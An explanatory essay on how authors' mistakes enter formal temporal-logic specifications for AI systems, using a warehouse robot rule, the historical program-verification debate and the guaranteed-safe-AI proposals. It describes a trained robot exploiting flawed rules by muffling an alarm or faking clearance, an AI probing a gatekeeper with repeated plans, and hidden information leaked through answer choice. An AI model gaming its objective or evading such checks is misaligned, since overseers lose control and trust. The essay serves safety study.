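# Human error in writing formal specifications for AI systems

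## What a formal specification is and where an author's mistake enters it

A formal specification defines which behaviours of a system are acceptable, in a language with an exact meaning. Engineers have long written such specifications for circuits and programs. In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for describing how things change over time, as a language for checking software. Researchers now also write specifications in LTL and related logics for AI systems, mostly for robots and lately for language-model agents. They do so because a computer can check a system against an exact specification, or train a system on it.

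It is difficult to write a specification that states what people want. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of briefs from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the designer of a machine learning system to King Midas, who got "exactly what you wished for" rather than what he wanted. The difference between what people want and what their specification states is usually called the intent gap. Part of this gap comes from authoring errors, which are mistakes made by the person who writes the specification.

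### Traces and formulas

Suppose the manager of a warehouse sets a rule for a robot that works near a loading bay: when the alarm sounds, the robot keeps out of the loading bay until a person gives clearance. To write this rule in LTL, an author first chooses yes-or-no facts, called atomic propositions. *Alarm* is true at the step when the alarm sounds, *clear* is true at the step when clearance arrives, and *bay* is true at every step the robot spends in the bay. *Alarm* and *clear* are signals that last one step.

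A trace is a record of which facts are true at step 0, step 1, step 2 and so on without end. An LTL formula accepts or rejects a whole trace, and a trace that the formula accepts satisfies it. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), who studied how people read and write LTL, set out the standard definitions. A formula with no temporal operator, such as ¬bay ("not in the bay"), concerns step 0 alone. The operators extend its reach:

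- G P ("always") holds if P holds from every step onward.
- F P ("eventually") holds if P holds from at least one step onward.
- P U Q ("until", the strong form) holds if Q holds at some step and P holds at every step before it.
- P W Q ("weak until") holds if P U Q holds, or if P simply holds for ever.

The last two differ only in that U requires Q to become true eventually, while W also allows Q never to become true if P always holds.

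### How a formula directs a system

A formula can be used to assign rewards in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) describes the common method. Software converts the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the trace step by step and moves between internal states, some of them marked as accepting. The learner gets a reward of 1 each time the automaton visits an accepting state. If future rewards are discounted appropriately, a learner that maximises this reward also maximises the probability that its trace satisfies the formula. The automaton also serves as memory, since the right move for the warehouse robot depends on whether an alarm is still outstanding, which a view of the bay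 does not show. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) defines a related device, the reward machine, as a finite-state machine that gives a reward on each transition, with an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for irreversible failure.

A formula can also be used to block actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software for building a shield, which stops a learner from taking unsafe actions. For every action in every situation, the software computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state even if the system acts as safely as possible afterwards. The paper's sample configuration computes this risk over the next 15 steps and blocks any action whose risk exceeds 5 percent. The calculation needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.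 The user supplies that model, the safety property, the threshold and a function that translates observations into the model's terms, and can get any of the four wrong.

The same idea works for language models that act through software tools, where the trace is the list of tool calls. Before each call runs, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, check it against rules such as "authenticate before accessing data". With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, conformance to the rules rose from 77.4 to 100 percent.

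The most ambitious use of a formal specification is to prove that a system meets it. A model checker explores every possible run of a model of the system and either confirms that all of them satisfy the formula or returns a counterexample (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*). Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" would add a checker, called a gatekeeper, that lets an AI's output reach the world only with a proof that the output meets the specification.

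How serious a mistake is depends on the formula's role. A safety constraint only forbids certain states or actions, and the system's purpose is defined elsewhere. A complete objective is meant to capture everything that matters about a task, so that a system can optimise it. Manganaris and colleagues give the example "always periodically return to the charging station". This is a sensible condition alongside a reward for tidying objects, but if it is the only objective, the best solution is for the robot to park at the charger and never leave.

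All three uses test a system against the text. This is verification, which checks that the system meets the specification. Validation checks that the specification states what people wanted, and a proof about the system cannot establish that. For the shop assistant that Kamath and colleagues tested, shop policy allows a refund only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. Their formula allows a refund if the payment method matches the original or if its identifier contains the text "gift_card". They call this a faithful translation, but it omits the words "existing" and "in the customer's account". The refund tool may well reject a stranger's gift card, but the formula allows it, so an agent could satisfy the formula while sending money to the wrong person.

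### Three attempts at the loading bay

Here are three ways an author might write the site manager's rule.

(a) alarm → (¬bay U clear)

(b) G(alarm → (¬bay U clear))

(c) G(alarm → (¬bay W clear))

The table sets them against four traces. In each of them the alarm sounds once, at step 3.

| What happens | What the site manager wants | (a) | (b) | (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot enters the bay at step 4; clearance comes at step 6 | reject | accept | reject | reject |
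| Robot stays out for good; clearance never comes | accept | accept | reject | accept |
| Robot is in the bay at step 3, leaves at step 4 and stays out until clearance at step 9 | accept | accept | reject | reject |
| Robot sets off the clearance signal itself at step 4 and enters at step 5 | reject | accept | accept | accept |

Version (a) lacks the G, so it applies only at step 0. If the alarm is silent then, the "if" part is false, the formula holds, and the robot can ignore every later alarm. Greenman and colleagues saw this mistake so often that they labeled it ImplicitG, meaning that the writer takes the "always" for granted. They also found that people make the most mistakes when translating from English to LTL. The error in (a) is a mistranslation, because the formula does not mean what its writer intended, even if the writer understood the site manager perfectly.

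Version (b) includes the G operator and rejects a robot that enters without clearance, but it also rejects one that correctly waits outside on a night when nobody gives clearance. Its automaton needs three states, *free*, *waiting* and *failed*. An alarm moves it from *free* to *waiting*, and clearance moves it back. If the robot is in the bay before clearance arrives, the automaton moves to *failed* permanently. Only *free* is accepting, and a satisfying trace has to keep returning to it. In training, a robot therefore gets no reward while it waits outside, and if clearance never comes, its whole run counts as a failure. Anything that returns the automaton to *free* is rewarded, such as pressing the clearance button or pestering the night guard. Muffling the alarm is rewarded too, because the automaton then never enters *waiting*.

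Two different mistakes can lead an author to (b). One author knows that clearance may never come and believes that U allows for this. Greenman and colleagues list this confusion as WeakU, and it is again a mistranslation. Another author knows the logic well but misreads the rule, taking "until a person gives clearance" as an assurance that somebody always will. This is a misunderstood requirement. Both authors write the same formula, so only asking what they intended would show which mistake each had made. A logic course would help the first author, but the second needs to check the rule with the site manager. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019) makes the same distinction for robot missions, between resolving the ambiguities of the requirement and then getting the temporal logic right. Even very plain English can be ambiguous. Given the sentence "Blue will turn on", about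 a coloured light, some participants in Greenman and colleagues' study wrote a formula in which the light has to be off first. They had reasonably read "turn on" as a change, but the question meant only that the light would be on now or later.

Published templates do not settle the choice between U and W either. The pattern library in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) writes "avoid until" with the strong U, as in (b), which makes sense for a robot whose mission includes reaching the thing it is waiting for. An older catalogue of ready-made formulas, *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, uses W in its entry for "P is false after Q until R". With alarm, clear and bay filled in, that entry is equivalent to (c). The entry above it, for "between Q and R", looks similar but applies only if R eventually happens. An author who picked that entry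 would let the robot drive into the bay during an alarm if clearance never came.

Version (c) is therefore what a competent author with a good reference book would write. It handles the night without clearance correctly but fails in the last two rows of the table. If the robot is already in the bay when the alarm sounds, it violates the formula at that step, before it can move. A system trained on (c) is penalized whatever it does next. When no action is safe, Pranger and Könighofer's shield falls back to the least unsafe ones, which makes the robot leave if the exit is one step away. If the exit is three steps away, every action keeps the robot in the bay for another step and so carries a risk of 1, and the shield permits them all, including driving further in. The author could start the duty one step after the alarm, but that helps only a robot next to the door. To write the right clause,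 somebody has to ask the site manager how quickly the robot should get out, by which route, and whether it may put down its load first.

The other gap in (c) is that *clear* represents a signal, although the site manager spoke of a person. Whoever writes the code that sets *clear* to true decides what counts as clearance. If any message on the warehouse network counts, the robot can send one itself. Version (c) removes the reward for ending the wait, since *waiting* is now an accepting state too. But a robot with deliveries to make inside the bay still gains from an early clearance, and nothing in (c) discourages it from arranging one. The English rule is hardly better, because it does not specify which person may give clearance, or whether clearance from a person the robot has misled would count.

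In both gaps, the text omits a case that matters. When a formula leaves out part of its English requirement, a reader who compares the two has a fair chance of noticing. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) classifies the errors in formulas that language models wrote from English requirements, and this kind of omission was the most frequent, with 32 instances. Wrongly formed propositions came next with 29, and 18 formulas lacked a temporal operator they needed. The robot already in the bay is harder to notice because the English doesn't mention it either, so a line-by-line comparison would not reveal the omission.

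### The objection

A site manager could have a correct proof that the robot satisfies (c), and the robot could still clear itself to enter. Greenman and colleagues warn that if a user misunderstands the property, "there are no safeguards", and the tool applies it regardless. They add that a formula and a system can be wrong in the same way, in which case the checker finds no counterexample. The objection to formal specification as a route to safe AI builds on this. It holds that a proof moves error from the machine to the author of the statement rather than removing it, and that the author makes more mistakes as the statement grows. The loading-bay rule is seventeen words long, and three attempts to formalize it have produced no correct formula.

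The objection would be weak if careful authors rarely made mistakes, or if a short list of prohibitions were enough to make a capable AI safe. It would be much stronger if a useful specification needed thousands of clauses, with a steady rate of error in each. Its strength also depends on what can catch the mistakes. Reviewers might find them, or a second author working independently might, though two people who both read "until" as a promise will agree with each other and both be wrong. Some proposals reduce how much people have to write, by inferring the specification from demonstrations of good behaviour or by having a machine draft it. Others use a machine to search for behaviour that satisfies the text but defeats its purpose. Some errors will survive all of this, and for those it matters whether anyone can still correct the specification once the system is running.

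## The case that a proof only moves the error to the specification

Computer scientists argued over this objection long before anyone raised it against AI. Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification, called programming an exact science because anyone could in principle deduce from a program's text everything that would happen when it ran. Researchers who followed him tried to prove that programs met their formal specifications. From the late 1970s onwards, critics doubted that such a proof gave much reason to trust the program.

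### Proofs that nobody reads

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". They argued that in mathematics a written proof does not settle whether a theorem is true. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. More recently, an American group and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object, exchanged proofs, and could not find the mistake in either. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because others find errors as they read the proof, restate it in their own terms and use the result elsewhere.

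Few people, if any, read proofs about programs. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer with a 300-line input/output package and a 20,000-line verification of it. Nobody would read the verification, so people could only accept it on faith.

That part of the argument has not held up well. Six months later the journal printed readers' letters, *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), in which W. D. Maurer answered that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either. Programmers trust the compiler. Researchers have since proved the correctness of most of a C compiler, CompCert, and of an operating system kernel, seL4, and software checks those proofs.

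De Millo and colleagues' argument about specifications has lasted better. People's wish for a program is informal and the program is formal, so someone has to step from one to the other, and that step "must necessarily be informal". They also thought a proof that program and specification agree had value only if people had derived the two independently. In practice, when a program fails, its programmers change either the program or the specification to fit the other until the two match. Real specifications are also long. The French National Railroad's payroll needed more than 3,000 pay rates, and the specifications of working systems were often about as long as the systems themselves and changed daily.

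Joshua Turner, who worked at a life insurance company, made this point in the letters. Before a verifier can use a specification, somebody has to encode it in machine-readable form. Turner wrote that this encoding is itself a program, and that its author can make all the mistakes programmers make. The verifier then shows only that two encodings agree. On the software blog Shape of Code, Derek Jones describes formal methods today in nearly the same way, as writing two programs and calling one of them the specification.

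Maurer believed in verification but conceded that, although programmers can prove that a program meets its specification, "we have no way of proving what users want". He compared a verified program to union members who work to rule, slowing everything down by following every instruction to the letter. He expected the bugs that remain after a proof to be of this kind, such as a program sending out a cheque for $0.00 because nobody specified that it shouldn't.

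De Millo and colleagues replied by asking why anyone would write the program at all if the specification were less prone to error. An example in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), by the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, answers this question. The specification for a milk round is one sentence: make one delivery at each store and drive the shortest possible total distance. The program has to find the route, which is much harder. A specification can therefore be shorter than the program and easier to get right. Turner's complaint that a proof compares two equally fallible texts is strongest when the specification is nearly as long as the program, as the railway payroll's would be.

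### Chips, models and the moon

The philosopher James Fetzer's objection to verification concerned the machine that runs the program rather than the specification. Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program verification* that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, whereas a program is a causal model of that structure and runs on a physical computer. Since people learn what physical things do from experience, he concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

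In a letter titled *Editorial Process Verification*, ten verification researchers (Ardis et al., 1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous." They complained that he was attacking a parody, since nobody in the field promised absolute certainty about running machines. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had promised such certainty in print. He denied having called verification useless and said that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee what a program will do.

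Later that year, the logician Jon Barwise tried to sort out the quarrel in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. He observed that every use of mathematics on the physical world relies on a model, and that a theorem about the model is true of the world only as far as the model fits. If this ruled out program verification, it would rule out engineering too. William Bevier and two colleagues, whose letter Barwise quotes, made the same point about physical AND gates, which do not always behave like the Boolean function but come close enough for the difference not to matter. Barwise thought models of computers were better than most because people build computers and understand them fairly well. He warned against forgetting that the model and the thing are different, which he called the Fallacy of Identification. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the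 problem of Fetzer*, reaches much the same conclusion, that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would give up testing.

People did commit the fallacy, and it had consequences in the case of Viper, a microprocessor that researchers at the British defence ministry designed in the 1980s for safety-critical uses. Its promoters advertised it as formally proved. Avra Cohn at Cambridge, who had carried out much of the proof work, objected in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) that people were claiming more than they had proved. Her proofs related an abstract description of the chip to more detailed ones, but even the most detailed was far from a description of the physical chip. No proof could have reached the silicon itself, or established that the most abstract description was what a customer needed. Cohn nevertheless rejected Fetzer's analysis in print. Charter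 Technologies, a company that had licensed the chip, sued the ministry over the promoters' claims, but it went into liquidation before a court could rule.

Smith had already considered errors about the world outside the machine. His main example is a false alarm of 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The people who met to assess the threat did not believe the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time. The moon had risen, and the radar was picking up its reflection. Smith argues that a proof of the system's correctness would not have prevented the alarm, because the designers' model of the sky did not include the moon. They would have based the specification on that model, and the program would have met it.

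For this reason Smith wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency" between a program and a specification. He used a factoring program to show how little such consistency can guarantee. The specification requires the program to take a number C and produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets it, enters 14, expects 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The author then adds that neither A nor B may be 1, and the program returns −1 and −14, which still meets the specification. The obvious next repair, requiring both numbers to be greater than 1, introduces a new error because no such pair exists when C is prime, so no program can satisfy the specification.

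Smith also described a temptation that matters for AI. The behavior of people and the outside world is hard to formalize, so a designer who wants a proof is under pressure to specify the system's internal actions instead. The designer then proves that the system will raise the voltage on a certain line, when people wanted it to launch a missile only if the attack is real. Whoever wrote the loading-bay rule gave in to the same temptation by letting *clear* stand for a signal, which is easier to formalize than a person's considered permission.

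By 1996 Hoare had changed his mind about what caused software failures. He wrote that researchers in formal methods, and he more than most, had expected programmers to adopt proofs as programs grew larger and more critical. Instead, programs had grown enormously without them. Nearly all the failures that had occurred came from poor analysis of requirements or poor management, which proofs of programs would not have fixed.

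### The objection applied to AI

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI want proofs that hold relative to a world model and a safety specification. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024), a talk by the maintainer of a popular software-testing library, applies Smith's argument to this scheme. It argues that formal methods have difficulty with each of the gaps between the properties people care about, the specification, the implementation and the real world. Adding a world model does not close these gaps ("you've just moved it around a bit"), since somebody still has to show that the model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why, but still wants verification as one method among several.

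The example in the talk is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Biologists do not yet know what all of human DNA does, and Hatfield-Dodds estimates that the missing science would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The specification would also have to define harm, and a DNA sequence can do harm by encoding a new virus, by altering a human cell it is inserted into, or in ways nobody has thought of. Defenders of such proposals reply that they mean narrower questions, such as whether a machine can make any of certain listed pathogens. Someone could write that specification, but a machine that satisfies it could still make a dangerous pathogen that is missing from the list.

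A rule that a chatbot must never produce misinformation is even harder to write down. A ban on false statements would still let the chatbot mislead people with a genuine photograph from a different war. A ban on misleading statements is hard to check because whether a statement misleads depends on who reads it and where they repost it, and a trace of the chatbot's outputs contains neither. A sensor and a line on the floor, by comparison, are almost enough to check that "the robot is in the bay".

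Dodds, who scopes verification projects for Galois' clients, makes the most practical version of the objection in *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025). Dodds thinks engineers could verify GCC, a huge and widely used compiler, if someone paid them enough, because they know what a compiler should do. A web browser is different because nobody can state precisely and coherently what a browser is. When Dodds asks clients whether their specification should allow some behaviour, they tend to say they have never thought about that situation.

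Galois spent several years working with the association that maintains the PDF standard to specify the PDF format, and designed a new language for the purpose. The resulting specification matches neither what PDF readers do nor what the engineers think they should do. This is partly for commercial reasons. Users blame the reader when a file won't open, so every reader tries to repair broken files, and each repairs them a little differently. In a large collection of PDFs, some are plainly good and some plainly malicious, but for the majority Dodds cannot say which they are. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels are easier to specify, and verification has had its successes in these fields.

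Dodds predicted that if AI made proofs easy to produce, people would quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck, because "Even Claude can't tell us what to want." Proofs did become easy to produce. By November 2026, when Keles wrote *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), Claude had written a billion lines in the proof language Rocq for a single project. Keles, a software researcher who is optimistic about verification, wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead name the properties they have proved of the system and everything they have trusted without proof.

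In the past, when researchers announced a verified compiler or kernel, others assumed that the properties were worth proving, because the proof took so much work and proving something trivial would have embarrassed the researchers. Reviewers also read the definitions, and other people built on the results. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, but the number of reviewers has not grown to match. In 1979, De Millo and colleagues worried that nobody would read the proofs. Software now checks proofs, but nobody has automated the reading of definitions and specifications to the same standard, and people have far more of them to read than before.

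Ivan Gavran also revisited the 1979 paper in 2026. Aktagon Signals' *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026), a summary of Gavran's post, divides the paper into six arguments and explains that they are worth revisiting because AI agents write code that people do not fully understand, so people need other grounds for trusting it. With hindsight, Gavran rejects most of the paper's strongest claims, but improvements in provers do not affect the paper's remark about the informal step.

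### Three claims inside the objection

People who say that a proof only moves the error to the specification may mean that nobody can prove a specification matches what people want, that specifications are in practice wrong, or that a wrong specification is no better than none. They often switch between these claims without noticing, and the evidence for each is different.

No proof can show that a specification matches what people want, because a proof connects formal statements and a wish is not a formal statement. If the site manager writes out the loading-bay rule more precisely, someone still has to ask whether the new text matches what people want. It may also be unclear whose wish counts. Smith imagines a people who want peace, a president who takes this to mean a strong defence, a defence department that takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and so on down to a technician who has to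 tell a two-volt signal from a four-volt one.

But the same is true of every other way of telling a machine what to do. A tester has to decide which outputs pass. People who train a model on examples have to decide which examples are good, and no proof shows that their labels express what anyone wants. De Millo and colleagues said that, as antiformalists, they would not object to verification on this ground. They only wondered how believers in formal rigour could accept the informal step.

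A mistake in a specification can still do more damage than a mistake in a test because, as Keles points out, a test result concerns one case and a proof concerns all cases. A tester who expects the wrong answer spoils one check, whereas a wrong clause can spoil a guarantee about every run. But a person who sees the factoring program return 1 and 14 knows at once that something is wrong, without having written down what factoring is for. That is a good reason to run a verified system and look at what it does. Paulson reports that the seL4 developers do this, and that some of their tests of fully verified code check whether its interface is what they intended.

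The participants in these debates offered mostly impressions of how often specifications are wrong in practice. Maurer thought programs usually contained more specification errors than programming errors. Richard Hill, another of the 1979 letter writers, had worked with statistical software for ten years and agreed that specification errors were the more serious kind. He cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, which spent 48 percent of their staff hours on maintaining and enhancing existing programs. Of that time, 40 percent went on enhancements for users and only 17 percent on emergency fixes and routine debugging. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because users ask for enhancements when their wishes change as well as when somebody misunderstood them, and few of those organisations can have had a formal specification.

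The record of verified software is more encouraging. Paulson mentions a study of C compilers that found bugs only in the unverified parts of CompCert, and he thinks the evidence suggests that bugs do not turn up in verified code. But compilers are among the things that Dodds considers easy to specify. The PDF project failed because there was no agreed intention for a specification to capture, and better authors would not have changed that. Some of what people want from AI systems resembles a compiler's job in this respect, but other goals, such as avoiding harm, look much more like PDF.

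Even if most specifications contain errors, a wrong one may still be better than none, depending on what it rules out. In *Fetzer*, Ladkin (2019) gives the limiting case of a specification logically equivalent to "true", which any program can be proved to meet in a single step. Ladkin meant to refute Fetzer's claim that verification is impossible, but the example also shows that a successful verification can be worthless, since that specification excludes nothing. By contrast, the Rust programming language guarantees that code in its safe subset will not generate memory errors. Such a program may still do many other bad things, but programmers find the guarantee well worth having.

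An incomplete specification usually helps. In *using formal methods*, Wayne judges that getting from 95 to 99 percent correct takes much more work than getting from 85 to 95, and advises most people to stop early. Wayne still expects their software to be much better than it would be without a specification. Smith had doubts about the word "correctness", but thought attempting a proof was very useful because it forces people to spell out their model, and they find mistakes as they do so.

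A wrong specification can still leave people worse off in two ways, the first of which is misplaced confidence. De Millo and colleagues called this the Titanic effect, in which designers who believe that a system cannot fail remove the redundancy that would have limited the damage from a failure. Their example comes from the notes on Euclid, a programming language whose designers made no special provision for handling exceptions because they expected all Euclid programs to be verified.

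The other danger comes from optimisation, and the debates about ordinary software hardly touch it. A system in training effectively searches for whatever earns reward, including gaps in its instructions, while the program that sends out a cheque for $0.00 does no such searching. Version (b) of the loading-bay rule rewards a robot for muffling the alarm, which a robot trained only to move boxes would have had no reason to do. A mistake in a complete objective can thus create a new danger. If a safety constraint merely omits a case, the robot can do in that case only what it could have done without the constraint, but people are still at greater risk if the site manager, having seen the proof, has taken down the barrier in front of the bay.

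## The case that a short, explicit specification is the best place for the remaining error

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI mostly accept that no proof can show a specification is right. They argue that people are most likely to find a mistake about what they want if it is in a short text that anyone can inspect. When a company instead trains a model on examples, such mistakes are spread through the training data and people's ratings of the model's answers.

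In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out the design that most of this debate is about. They want developers of dangerous AI systems to demonstrate safety in advance, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants must, and doubt that testing can do this. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

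### A model, a specification and a verifier

The design combines a world model, a safety specification that refers to the states in that model, and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof that the AI's output satisfies the specification according to the model or, failing that, an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. The AI can remain a black box because the proof concerns its output. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code.

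People need the world model because they care about outcomes. Without it, an engineer can specify only how outputs relate to inputs, for example that a controller never opens two valves at once, and hope that this keeps the tank from bursting. Smith described this temptation.

The design makes some allowance for errors in the model. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If the verifier proves that a system meets its specification for n steps, the system should do so in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, that is about 90 percent over 100 steps and 37 percent over 1,000. This calculation doesn't account for mistakes in the specification, such as version (c) of the loading-bay rule, which is wrong however accurate the model is. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest checking a system against several specifications, or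 against a probability distribution over them, which helps if at least one covers a case that the others miss.

They also exclude specifications that a system could satisfy better and better indefinitely. A reward for every box moved always gives a robot a reason to move more boxes. If the specification instead limits the probability of a collision, the robot gains nothing by trying harder once it is below the limit.

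### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of obtaining a specification by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | Specification | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | A pool of human judges evaluates the system's safety | Their judgement |
| 2 | A text in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | The text |
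| 3 | Formal statements of limited properties that are fairly easy to express | The whole formal text |
| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks link some human concepts to physical states | The formula |
| 5 | Many formal parts, which an AI writes | An audit of every part |
| 6 | Formal statements of comprehensive properties, which take great effort to express | The whole formal text |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | All their wishes, however anyone obtains them |

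The three formulas for the loading bay are at level 3. At level 4, the author could keep version (c) but replace the signal *clear* with a neural network trained to recognise a person giving permission. The robot could no longer clear itself by sending a message, but it might find something the network mistakes for permission. At level 5, an AI would write further clauses about the exit route, the time limit and the load, and the site manager would have to check them all. A level 6 specification might cover safe conduct throughout the warehouse.

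Ranking level 6 above level 3 assumes that the level 6 specification is correct and doesn't account for how likely that is. If long formal texts contain more mistakes than short ones, a level 3 specification may be the safer choice. The early projects that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend are close to level 3. They include a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time.

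Engineers routinely write specifications for automatic controllers, but proponents of short specifications concede that the task gets harder as AI systems work in more open-ended settings. To specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, an author would need a very detailed world model, since whether advice does harm depends on many facts. The author could forbid only advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

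Authors can replace harm with a proxy that is easier to measure and usually accompanies it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that the proxy may stop tracking harm when a system optimises for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law, and that a specification may therefore need to be highly accurate if the system is good at planning. This is a problem even for a specification that only forbids things. An AI that keeps submitting plans to a gatekeeper after refusals is searching for one that passes. If it also has a goal of its own, it may well find one that passes and serves that goal.

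The paper's worked examples vary greatly in how much they require of the specification's author. For translating a program from C to Rust, the specification is that both programs behave the same way and that the new one lacks certain kinds of vulnerability. Nobody has to write down what the program is for, although the translation will inherit any mistake in the original's behaviour. The specification for a household robot includes making sure that no harm comes to humans, and the one for an AI that manages the climate requires a stable climate and a healthy ecosystem, but these two are short only because they are written in English.

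### Ammann's replies

In early 2025 Nora Ammann, one of the paper's authors, answered critics who doubted that anyone could write good enough specifications. Ammann pointed out that specification writers don't have to capture human preferences as a whole. They define which states a system may enter in one particular use, and state separately what it should achieve, which leaves them much less to write. An engineer who runs an electricity grid, one of Ammann's examples of a suitable use, knows which conditions damage the equipment and needn't say what people want electricity for. But version (c) of the loading-bay rule is also only a ban, and it is still wrong in two cases, even though its author didn't have to say what the site manager wants overall.

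Ammann added that engineers could verify that the system stays in states from which a simpler backup controller could return it to safety, which is easier than verifying safety as a whole. Somebody still has to define the safe states.

A further suggestion was to use narrow AI systems to find gaps by showing authors surprising consequences of what they have written. This would probably work for the robot that is already in the bay when the alarm sounds, because the site manager would see immediately from the trace that the formula counts the robot as a violation even though it was allowed to be there. The false clearance would be harder to find. Using only the three facts in the formula, the trace shows the alarm at step 3, clearance at step 4 and the robot entering at step 5, which looks fine. It doesn't record who sent the clearance, so the AI would need a more detailed description of the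 warehouse than the formula's author used.

Ammann also described requiring a proof that an AI's solution is the only one that satisfies the specification, so that the AI cannot exploit loose wording. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which limits its influence on the world to at most one bit. For example, if the specification for Smith's factoring program asks only for whole numbers A and B such that A × B = 14, eight pairs satisfy it, counting order and negative numbers. An AI that can choose any of them or decline could pass on about 3.2 bits of hidden information. If the specification also requires 1 < A ≤ B, only 2 and 7 remain. Most practical tasks have many acceptable solutions, and for those Ammann would settle for a limit on how much choice the AI has. A unique answer can still be wrong if the specification contains a mistake.

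Ammann's most general reply was that most approaches to AI safety have an intent gap, but this one at least has an explicit specification that different people can audit. Ammann contrasted it with Constitutional AI, in which a developer trains a model on a written list of principles. Anyone can read the principles, but it isn't clear how they affect what the model does. Ammann granted that an explicit specification does not close the gap by itself.

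Dalrymple and colleagues expect that regulators and the public could challenge the assumptions in such a text, and that countries that don't trust each other could check that an AI system complies with it, much as parties to nuclear treaties check each other's activities. They also expect that developers could verify new systems against an existing specification at much lower cost. A specification that many systems share should attract more readers, but any mistake those readers miss will affect all the systems. The readers also have to understand it. The site manager probably can't read G(alarm → (¬bay W clear)) and would need someone to translate it back into English, and that translation could also be wrong.

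### An approved list and a board

Tegmark and Omohundro, who also co-wrote the paper, had argued in 2023 for a world of provably compliant machines. Omohundro argues that a powerful AI will probably find and exploit every weakness in a system, so a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe. In a comment on Andrew Dickson's critical essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he emphasized designing systems so that people can formally verify their safety.

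Hatfield-Dodds criticised this pair's best-known example, a DNA synthesis machine. Omohundro answered that they had never proposed to prove which sequences are safe for humans. In their scheme, an authority such as a biosafety board decides which sequences are safe and lists them. A gatekeeper between the AI and the machine checks only that the requested sequence is on the list.

A list of prohibited pathogens lets through any that its authors forgot, whereas a list of permitted sequences makes the machine reject any that the board forgot, which delays some researcher.

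The formal part also becomes very small, and there is little to mistranslate in "the sequence is on the list". The board now has to do the difficult biology, but its job is easier than defining harm in a formula, because it can judge one sequence at a time, ask for experiments and say no when it is unsure. It can still approve something dangerous, and the gatekeeper will then let it through every time.

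The board's job gets harder if customers can join approved pieces together. A thousand approved pieces make a million ordered pairs, too many for any board to review by hand. The board would need a rule about combinations, which someone would have to write. Ammann's sketch for biosecurity includes such a rule. It would screen sequences that people could make by ordinary bench-top manipulation for proteins that could help a virus enter human cells. The rule is deliberately too strict, and Ammann notes that it would flag some useful drugs. It is also too lenient in places, since a toxin gene may do harm without helping anything enter a cell.

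Approved lists work best where refusing is safe. If a DNA synthesis machine refuses an order, the only harm is the delay. The robot in the loading bay has no safe way to refuse, because staying where it is also breaks the rule.

### Hatfield-Dodds's rejoinder

Hatfield-Dodds, who was at the workshop where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was drafted, answered Ammann with a short comment. The main complaint was that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains and leave out natural language when they discuss whether the method is feasible, but talk about guarantees for current or near-future AI when they discuss why it matters. Hatfield-Dodds admitted that these were often different advocates.

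Ammann's replies partly bear this out. Ammann thinks the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because language is too open a domain to specify safety formally. But some of the systems it is meant for may be able to model and exploit human psychology, and another commenter asked how anyone would write a specification against that. Ammann's design avoids needing such a specification by containing the AI and using only outputs that pass the check. That may well be safe, but it limits the AI to tasks that somebody can specify, such as running a grid or writing certain kinds of software. It also doesn't protect against an equally capable chatbot that another company has released without a gatekeeper.

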